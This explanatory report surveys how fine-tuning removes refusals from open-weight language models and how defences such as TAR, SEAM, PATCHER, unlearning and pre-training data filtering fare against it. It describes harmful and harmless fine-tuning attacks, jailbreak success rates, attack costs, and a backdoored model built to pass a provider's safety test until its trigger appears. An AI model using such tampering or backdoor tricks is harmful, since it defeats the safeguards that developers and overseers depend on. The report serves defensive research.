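Compare pre-training on 10 trillion tokens with fine-tuning the same model on 10 million:

(6 × N × 10⁷) / (6 × N × 10¹³) = 10⁻⁶

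N cancels out, so the fine-tuning takes one millionth as much computation as pre-training, whatever the size of the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, pre-training takes 4.8 × 10²³ operations and the fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷. A single chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 38 years to pre-train the model and 20 minutes to fine-tune it.

Ten million tokens, or around seven million words, is also a generous allowance. The harmful fine-tuning of 2023 used a hundred examples at most. The estimate leaves out failed attempts, the skill to run the training, and hardware with enough memory to hold the model, which is a serious obstacle for the very largest models. But forty failed attempts would still use only forty millionths of the compute used in the original training.

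Alignment uses much less data than pre-training, which may also make it easier to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that models are "elastic", meaning that under further training they tend to keep the patterns of the huge pre-training set and forget those of the small alignment set. The effect grows with model size and the amount of pre-training data. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the theory, models with more alignment training start out better behaved but deteriorate faster under harmful fine-tuning. If that holds generally, a developer cannot fix the problem just by adding more refusal examples. The evidence is incomplete because testing the idea systematically across all of pre-training and alignment was too expensive for the original researchers.

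### Harmless fine-tuning

People can also weaken a model's refusals without realising it, by training it on ordinary, harmless data. In the 2023 experiments, one pass through a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and Llama's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. A second collection had a smaller effect. Training on harmful examples does much more damage.

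Fine-tuning a model for medicine can weaken its safeguards. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one, so greater size gave no protection. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that medical, mathematical and general fine-tuning all substantially reduced refusal.

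Fine-tuning does not always weaken a model's safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found lower safety in three families of medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but a consistent improvement in a fourth, UltraMedical. *RefusalGuard* describes a way of fine-tuning that keeps most refusals with a small drop in performance on the new task. These methods work for people who want to keep the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone use them.

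Researchers still disagree about why harmless data does this. Qi and colleagues (2024) suspected shallow alignment, and a dataset full of answers that help straight away does train a model to begin by helping. *DataShield* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmless data still recognise harmful requests but comply more in general. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also found the internal representation of harm intact, and traced the failure to the later layers that turn it into a refusal. It disputes the common explanation that a few odd examples in the data conflict with the safety training. Such examples can cause the collapse, but it also happens without them.

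If so, cleaning the data will not be enough. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that blocking updates that point towards the weights that matter for safety may not be enough either, because the curvature of the loss can bend the path of training towards those weights even when the first updates avoid them. Under its assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so twice as much training does sixteen times the damage. Growth at that rate can last only for a while. In the 2023 experiments, more passes over harmless data did not necessarily make a model more harmful, probably because overtraining also made it worse at answering.

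### TamperBench

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of defences against tampering, but had tested them on different attacks with different measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. They included base models, post-trained models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

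Two of the nine kinds were harmless fine-tuning, included to represent accidents. Six were harmful fine-tuning, and the last altered the model's internal representations without changing its weights. The researchers tried 40 configurations of each fine-tuning method on each model, as a determined attacker might.

The researchers used StrongREJECT to score answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Because crude tampering can badly damage a model's general abilities, they also gave each model a general-knowledge exam, MMLU-Pro, and discarded any configuration that cut its result by more than a tenth. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful had dropped from 59 to 18 per cent on the exam, so its advice would have been of little use to a criminal.

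Every model failed. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21, with general ability largely intact.

| Model | Average over malicious tampering | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B (post-trained) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with CRL | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The post-trained Qwen models resisted tampering slightly better than their base versions. The post-trained Llama models resisted it less well than theirs, though the difference was slight at 8 billion parameters. After tampering, both versions of Llama-3-8B refused about equally often, but the post-trained one gave better answers when it complied. Training a model to be helpful apparently also makes it more useful to criminals. Mistral-7B-Instruct had weak safeguards to begin with, scoring 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 afterwards.

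The smallest models looked safer, but mainly because their answers were vaguer and less convincing. Larger models were no harder to alter. In a shorter set of trials, the same kind of harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Models the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro were not tested here.

The defences did poorly. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence in the abstract of an earlier version. Triplet, called CRL in the final version, reduced the average damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference to malicious tampering. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general-knowledge exam from about 45 per cent to about 18 per cent before any attack.

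Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none stopped the full-strength attack. Four of the seven left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended one on the two post-trained models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still failed to stop the tampering. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a much weaker attack, the harm score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. This suggests that training a model to resist modification can stop a weak attack.

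Some of the failures may not be due to the defences themselves. The team's version of one method, RSN-Tune, showed no benefit in a preliminary check, though neither did the original code. The study covers only defences that try to preserve refusals, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place. A high StrongREJECT score means that an answer is detailed and persuasive, not that it would work, so how dangerous a model is without its refusals has to be measured separately.

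TamperBench focuses on changes to the weights, but someone who runs a model may not need to change them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that they can manipulate the prompts or the model's internal representations with far fewer resources. In TamperBench, the attack on internal representations was comparatively mild for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but a defence that resisted every kind of fine-tuning would still leave models open to it.

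### Closed models fail too

Closed models are also vulnerable. In DeepSeek's tests, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 10.7 to 26.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 22.0 to 30.4 per cent for GPT-4o. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the TamperBench researchers, says the weaknesses they found may not be unique to open models, according to the University of Waterloo's statement on the results, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

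Closed models can be jailbroken too, so it is fair to object when someone treats them as safe. They are still easier to protect than open-weight models, because the provider can detect a jailbreak, block it for everyone and ban the accounts that used it. The attacker then has to find another jailbreak, whereas an open-weight model keeps complying once its refusals have been fine-tuned out.

Fine-tuning services blur the distinction between open and closed models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and in 2023 OpenAI's checks flagged none of the hundred harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded to fine-tune it. A stricter check by GPT-4 would have caught them all, but it missed another ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful. Fine-tuning on those ten still raised the model's harmfulness rate to 87.3 per cent. Casper and colleagues note that several later studies of tampering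 also used such services.

Even here the provider has options that the publisher of open weights lacks. It can add safety examples to every customer's training data. In the 2023 experiments, this cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after the hundred-example attack from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the original 1.8 per cent. The provider can also test the customer's model before switching it on, but a test can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues built a backdoored model that would have looked fairly safe in such a test, with a harmfulness rate of 4.2 per cent, but the rate rose to 63.3 per cent when the trigger was present. Because the customer never receives the altered weights, the provider can still delete them if it later finds that the test missed something.

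## Training a model to resist modification

A developer cannot stop people from changing weights they have downloaded. Research on tamper resistance has the more modest aim of making safeguards so expensive to remove that an attacker gains little from starting with the released model. The attacker could always train a model from scratch, so no safeguard can add more than the cost of doing that. An essay on biological risk, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, suggests that the practical limit may be much lower, because the attacker only has to restore the knowledge that is useful for the misuse, while training from scratch teaches a model everything it knows.

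Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals with about a millionth of the computation used in pre-training. Some researchers have tried to build more durable safeguards by attacking the model themselves before its release.

### Rehearsing the attack

The defence that other groups have examined most closely is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). TAR first adds an ordinary safeguard to a finished model. For knowledge about weapons, the safeguard is a form of machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. It scrambles the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes on the way to each token, when the text is about the forbidden subject. A second stage of training then hardens the safeguard, so it does not need to be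 robust at first.

The second stage has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the computer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on forbidden material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how safe the tampered copy still is and adjusts the original so that the next tampered copy will be safer. Then it discards the copy and simulates another attack. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times to protect against the recovery of weapons knowledge.

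In symbols, TAR looks for the weights that achieve

min over θ of E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λL_retain(θ)

Here θ is the set of weights the developer will release, and attack(θ) is what they become after a simulated attack. E is an average over different attacks. L_safety is low when the tampered model is still safe, L_retain is low when the untampered model is still good at everything else, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily L_retain counts. TAR minimises the danger of the model after tampering, whereas ordinary safety training would minimise L_safety(θ), the danger of the model as released.

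An obvious choice for L_safety would be one that falls as the attacker's own loss rises. With that choice, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps of an attack, but the loss stayed low afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training for uncertainty. They measured the entropy of the tampered model's next-token predictions on forbidden text,

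H = −Σ_v p(v) · ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v, and they set L_safety to −H so that training pushes the entropy up. If a model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, H is 0.69. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, H is only 0.06. So a model with high entropy is close to guessing.

L_retain has two parts. The first is the usual next-token loss on harmless text. The second is the squared distance between the model's internal representations of that text and those it had before hardening began. Penalizing this distance keeps the training from disturbing the rest of the model.

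Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the loss after a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation, so TAR computes the gradient of L_safety at the tampered weights and applies it to the original ones. Suppose the simulated attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.80, where the gradient is 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring L_retain, the original weight becomes 0.50 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.47.

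### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with several unlearning methods, including the well-known RMU. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on expert knowledge that is close to hazardous but not itself hazardous. Random guessing yields a score of 25 per cent. The scores after tampering are averages over 28 fine-tuning attacks.

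| Subject | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering | Other subjects, RMU and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 31.2%, 57.7% | 24.0%, 31.3% | 65.8%, 54.9% |
| Chemical security | 27.5%, 44.6% | 29.2%, 27.6% | 67.6%, 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5%, 39.9% | 26.3%, 29.5% | 66.8%, 55.8% |

Much of the knowledge that RMU had apparently removed came back, but TAR kept scores near the level of guessing, even after some attacks of 5,000 steps, compared with 64 in the rehearsals. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR failed against two of the 28 attacks, which used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute.

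TAR also reduced the model's general ability. The undefended model scored 68.2 per cent on subjects unrelated to chemical security, and the model trained with TAR scored more than ten points lower. A developer competing on benchmark scores would find this loss hard to accept.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the hardened model still complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary one, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

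### The re-tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR along with an earlier defence, RepNoise, which also scrambles a model's representations of harmful text. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model kept refusing over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Modest changes to the tests reversed both results. For TAR, running three of the original attacks five times each was enough. The most successful run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60 per cent, close to that of the undefended model. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they had not been misreported, but the defence's performance varied so much between runs that a single run was misleading.

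In an early version of TAR, the knowledge was accessible without tampering. The model scored about 25 per cent when Qi and colleagues put the exam questions in the standard form and over 45 per cent when they changed the form slightly. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR resisted some attacks and not others. Where it worked, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning, probably because huge gradients destabilised training. When training got through those steps smoothly, TAR gave little protection. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their safety loss to avoid a defence that acts only at the start of an attack, but apparently they did not fully succeed.

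Averaging results across attacks can hide a defence's failure, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Suppose a defence holds a model's score to 25 per cent against 27 attacks, but the 28th raises it to 60 per cent. The average is (27 × 25 + 60) / 28 = 26.25 per cent, which looks excellent. The number of attacks can also exaggerate their variety. In TAR's biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 attacks were versions of the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data.

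Qi and colleagues recommend that claims about a model's resistance to modification be as narrow as the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model could name the kinds of modification that its developers tried and report the worst result over repeated runs. It would also help if someone who understands the defence and wants to break it designed the attacks.

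*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) addresses another gap in the usual tests, which measure a model only before and after an attack. It checked eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. At each check it multiplied safety (the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model got wrong) by general ability (the model's average share of correct answers on three other exams), then combined the products over the whole attack. Llama 3 with TAR came last, with an average safety of 0.917 but an average ability of only 0.144.

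Random guessing on four-option questions would score 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for ability, so the TAR model did worse than guessing on both kinds of exam. It had probably stopped giving usable answers. A score that multiplies safety by ability penalises this even if it happens only to the attacker's copy, which a defender might not mind. In TamperBench, however, TAR had already ruined the model's general ability before any attack.

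The top two models in Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, had no special defence against tampering. The best of the three defended Llamas scored 0.321, and a slightly newer Llama without a defence scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per exam, that difference is too small to mean much.

### Does unlearning delete anything?

Unlearning would be an ideal safeguard for open weights if it completely removed the targeted knowledge, because an attacker cannot recover what is no longer there. But a low exam score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Qi and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which they fine-tune the model on material unrelated to the forgotten subject. If the knowledge comes back, it must have been in the weights all along.

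TAR and RepNoise both failed to make models resist modification. Training on a hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biosecurity score largely recovered after training on text that TAR's developers had selected as knowledge to keep.

Later work supports this finding. *KUDA* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks that unlearning methods tend to obscure knowledge instead of removing it. Storing the weights at lower precision, which people often do to save memory, can be enough to restore the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps.

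*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can restore unlearned knowledge. A model's internal representations are lists of numbers that vary much more along some directions than others. Existing unlearning methods change the representations along the directions with the most variation, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes along the minor directions are harder to reverse, so the proposed method concentrates on them. The paper reports much less recovery on the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, along with good performance on unrelated tasks.

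Some other tests are harder to interpret. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that made a 3-billion-parameter model forget almost everything about a set of invented authors. The method scored 0.970 out of 1 for forgetting while staying useful, and the next best method scored 0.828. Both methods did worse when the researchers trained the models on the forgotten facts again. But that training would also teach the facts to a model that had never seen them, so the result does not show that the models had kept the knowledge.

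*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses a more revealing test, in which a model relearns a small part of the forgotten material and then answers questions about all of it. If it correctly answers questions about the rest, the unlearning had only hidden that material. The paper describes existing methods as still vulnerable to relearning and several other attacks.

Another approach is to teach the model falsehoods about dangerous procedures, so that whatever an attacker extracts is wrong. Casper and colleagues note that edited beliefs often fail to carry over to related questions and can have side effects on the model's other knowledge. For now, models that never learned the material are much more resistant to modification than models trained to forget it.

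### Self-destructing models

A developer can try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, instead of trying to block the fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues proposed such self-destructing models in 2023, for an older type of language model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a more recent method, SEAM, which links the model's harmful and harmless abilities so that improving one damages the other.

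Let g_h be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its loss on ordinary, benign ones. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine similarity between them as low as possible:

cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (|g_h| |g_b|)

The cosine of the angle between the harmful-loss gradient g_h and the benign-loss gradient g_b is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When an attacker takes a small step to lower the harmful loss, the weights change by −ηg_h, where η is the learning rate, and the benign loss changes by about −η(g_h · g_b). If both gradients have a length of 1, their cosine is −0.8 and η is 0.1, the benign loss rises by about 0.08. After many such steps, the model should comply with requests for help with a crime but perform too poorly to be useful.

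The approximation holds only for small steps from the released weights, and an attacker who never fine-tunes the model avoids the damage. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested SEAM on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with TAR. Attacks that required few resources and no fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from below 10 per cent in most tests to between 16 and 96 per cent. TAR was generally more robust than SEAM.

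*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in a self-destructing model with 1 billion parameters. Both defences are designed for an attacker who has to teach the model something, but the model often already has the dangerous knowledge from pre-training. Kuo and colleagues propose also simulating one of the low-effort attacks during safety training, which lowered the success rates by only 10 to 20 per cent.

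### How much the best methods withstand

One of the stronger results of 2026 comes from a method called PATCHER, introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Like TAR, it rehearses attacks, but it can afford longer ones. PATCHER simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ (delta). It then trains the model on safe answers with the loss

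αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

The first term is the loss with the recorded damage added to the weights, and the second is the loss without it. The researchers set α (alpha) to 0.5, which weights the two equally. TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the model, while PATCHER uses the same δ for up to 1,000 updates.

The main tests put a model with 1.5 billion parameters through 2,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, the PATCHER model then gave harmful answers 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for a model with plain safety training and 91.2 per cent for the TAR model.

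These figures are for attack data similar to that used in PATCHER's rehearsals. The rate rose to 37.1 per cent on one unfamiliar dataset and 71.4 per cent on another. Plain safety training gave 76.1 per cent on the second, so PATCHER had lost most of its advantage there. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Real attackers choose their own data, so the results on unfamiliar datasets are a better guide to how well PATCHER would work in practice.

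PATCHER also partly protects against some attacks that do not change the weights. It cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak prompt from 53.5 to 15.0 per cent and another from 95.5 to 53.5 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that PATCHER would resist direct changes to the model's internal representations.

All these results come from PATCHER's own developers. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps. Each step usually uses several examples, and ten thousand examples in batches of 32 make only about 310 steps, so the difference in units may explain some of the gap. But TAR's developers reported its resistance in steps, and outside tests still found less than they had claimed.

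Several hundred steps is not a large obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. According to the essay on biological risk, undoing filtered pre-training, a stronger safeguard than any of these, costs about $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Computation also gets cheaper every year. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of r each year, the attack must cost at least B × rᵗ today to stay above an attacker's budget B for t years. The essay's example is an attacker with $10,000 and a developer who wants three years of protection. Hardware improvements alone lower the cost by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the attack must cost at least $10,000 × 1.4³ today, or about $27,000. Including better algorithms raises the factor to about 4.2 and the required cost to about $740,000. The second estimate is less certain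 because algorithms improve in jumps.

Larger models might be more expensive to tamper with. To explore this, the essay assumes that the cost follows

C = C₀(N/N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ parameters, N is the size of the larger model, and k determines how fast the cost grows. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion would need a k of about 2.1 to reach $27,000 and about 3.6 to reach $740,000. So the cost would have to grow faster than the square of the model's size. The essay found no published measurements of k for any safeguard, and there are reasons to expect a low value, since larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

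These figures leave out the skill an attacker needs, which is also a barrier. That barrier is likely to shrink as AI agents get better at the engineering involved. At best, tamper resistance of this kind can delay attackers and give other defences more time, but at present the delay is very short.

### Encrypted and hardware-locked weights

A developer could also distribute weights in a form that people cannot freely run or change. One way is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would publish an encrypted model, but only the developer would be able to encrypt inputs for it. Users would have the model on their own machines but would need the developer's help with every request.

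Casper and colleagues report that, in practice, existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 16,000 times as many.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which certify that it may run on them. The main difficulty is that everyone who wanted to use the model would need specialised secure hardware, which smaller organisations might not be able to afford. Somebody would also have to maintain the system as models and chips changed. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could help only in niche applications.

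Neither arrangement is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. Casper and colleagues discuss them as possible intermediate stages that would let a developer watch how people use a model before publishing its weights. Under the encrypted scheme, a hospital would have to send every request to the developer and would lose the privacy and offline use that make open weights attractive.

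## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model

Unlearning mostly hides knowledge that a model already has, and further training brings it back. A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the training data, which leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to restore. The developer has to do this during pre-training, long before anyone can test the finished model, and correcting a mistake may mean training again from the start.

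### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A handful of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals even on subjects the examples don't cover, because refusal is a single learned behavior that applies across subjects, and the model still has the underlying knowledge.

Facts don't generalise in this way, so teaching a model ten facts about viruses doesn't teach it an eleventh. To restore a missing body of knowledge, an attacker has to find the material, check that it is correct and train the model on enough of it, so the work grows with the amount that is missing. An attacker who can do all that also has less need of the model's help. Still, anyone who has the texts can teach a filtered model what they contain.

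### How a filter works

Pre-training data runs to trillions of tokens, which is far too much for people to read, and checking all of it with a large model would take a lot of compute. Filters therefore start with a fast, crude test and apply a more careful one only to the documents that the first test flags. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for knowledge related to biological weapons.

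The filter first checks each document against a list of key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on risky biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training set, as about 92 per cent did. This stage is simple text matching, so it needs no specialised chips.

The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell risky biology from ordinary biology and everything else. It estimates the probability that each document is risky, and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold. A paper on crop diseases may contain the word "pathogen" several times and still pass.

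Two numbers describe how well a filter works:

precision = dangerous documents removed / all documents removed

recall = dangerous documents removed / all dangerous documents

Suppose that 1,000 of a million documents are dangerous. The key terms flag 50,000 documents, including 950 of the dangerous ones. If the developer deletes everything flagged, recall is 95 per cent but precision is only 1.9 per cent, because 49,050 harmless documents are deleted too. If a classifier checks the 50,000 and removes 1,500, of which 900 are dangerous, precision rises to 60 per cent and recall falls to 90 per cent. The developer keeps 48,450 more harmless documents but lets 50 more dangerous ones through. The classifier cannot catch the 50 dangerous documents that the key terms missed, because it checks only flagged documents.

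The developer then decides what to do with the flagged text. Deleting it is simplest, but deleting a lot of biology leaves a model trained on less science. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted text with documents that contained the key terms but had passed the classifier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful text instead of deleting it. One version was a conversation in which a parent explains a sensitive subject to a child. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, so that developers don't have to discard a long, useful document because of one bad paragraph.

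### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. The models were identical in design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each read 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a final phase with more specialist and high-quality text. The models differed in how much the researchers had filtered out:

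| Model | Documents removed from main phase | Documents removed from final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weaker filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Stronger filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |

The stronger filter used the key terms alone and deleted every document they flagged. The weaker one added the classifier in the final phase, where it confirmed only about 53 per cent of the flagged documents and cleared the rest. The researchers had deliberately erred towards removing too much.

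The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation that went into training a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

The main test was the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice exam that TAR's developers also used. It is rather easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50. They therefore used two stricter versions. One kept the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

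On the version without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did better than the unfiltered model but not as well as unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of forbidden text. The researchers found no apparent loss of general ability on 53 non-biology subjects or on tests of common sense and reading. They concede that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

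The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to tampering after the longest attack, which fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered subjects over about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much tampering as the best post-training defences had withstood.

The filtered models also passed the test that TAR and RepNoise failed. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text left their biology scores unchanged, while it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. However, manipulating the filtered models' internal representations raised their multiple-choice scores, though not their scores on questions without visible options. The researchers suspect that this attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice exams.

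Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which fits the estimate of $200 for undoing filtered pre-training in a model of this size. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model was trained on. If the same papers were enough to restore the knowledge in a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fraction would be about 1/108,000.

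O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands, but they expect a shortage of good training text to be the main obstacle. WMDP's exams and collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless by design. Dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. The shortage would plausibly hinder a small group with no biologists, but it offers little protection against a state laboratory. The researchers did not measure how the quality of the text affects the attack.

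The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the risky papers, subtly in one version and drastically in another, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. The falsehoods seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The rewritten papers probably made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

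The evidence comes from small models without instruction training, tested on exam questions rather than laboratory work. It also comes from the defence's own developers, and similar results have held up poorly in outside tests before. The developers published the models, so other groups can attack them.

Anthropic ran its own filtering study in 2025. A review by Casper and colleagues cites it alongside *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological risks. Casper and O'Brien led both the review and *Deep Ignorance*, so the review is not an independent assessment. It also mentions that filtering did little in tests on gpt-oss.

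Developers disclose very little about their own filters. O'Brien and colleagues found several that mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. Many developers still do only basic filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. This falls short of TC260's advice to exclude weapons data.

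### Knowledge and attitudes

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues, and separately a group led by Li, trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. Both groups then gave the models safety training and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones.

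O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a series of harmful examples also worked on them.

Maini, Li and their colleagues suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model that has never read an insult may not recognise a request for one. This alone doesn't explain why filtering out biology didn't backfire too. O'Brien and colleagues think the difference is how much precise information a behaviour needs. Few documents contain the details of a laboratory technique, and a model can't work out the answer without them. Rudeness needs no special information, and neither does complying with a harmful request, which is ordinary helpfulness applied to the wrong task. A model can learn helpfulness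 from almost any text.

This is still a hypothesis, but other results fit it fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. However, Casper and colleagues list niche scientific topics among the cases where filtering fails. Perhaps a model can infer a narrow topic from related material, in which case the filter has to remove that material too.

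A developer who wants to shape a model's attitudes may do better by adding text to the pre-training data than by removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents and reports better-aligned models with little effect on general ability. The method does not obviously require filtering. But someone with the weights can still train the model towards different attitudes from those it learned in pre-training.

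### Where filtering falls short

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and gave their models each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. An open-weight model connected to a search engine can look up a great deal, and its user decides what it may search.

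This matters more when the search results are too technical for the user and the model can explain them than when the results would have been enough on their own.

Filtered models with circuit breaking added failed to answer even when given the summary, and they also held up better against several other attacks. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the text. An attacker willing to fine-tune a model would probably supply the text too.

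Filters also miss some dangerous material. A list of English key terms will not catch the same material in Russian or Chinese, and web data contains hundreds of languages. Even the small amount that gets through can be enough for a model to learn from. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an early language model that managed some basic French although its training data seemed to contain none. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. They also ask whether a capable model could assemble dangerous knowledge from individually harmless documents.

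A developer may not learn that a filter failed until a training run lasting months has finished. One cheaper remedy is to apply an ordinary unlearning method to the finished model and then train a fresh model to imitate it, in the hope that the new model copies its behavior without acquiring the knowledge that unlearning left hidden. Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can work, but O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee's team tested it only on models with up to 500 million parameters and against attacks of up to 500 steps.

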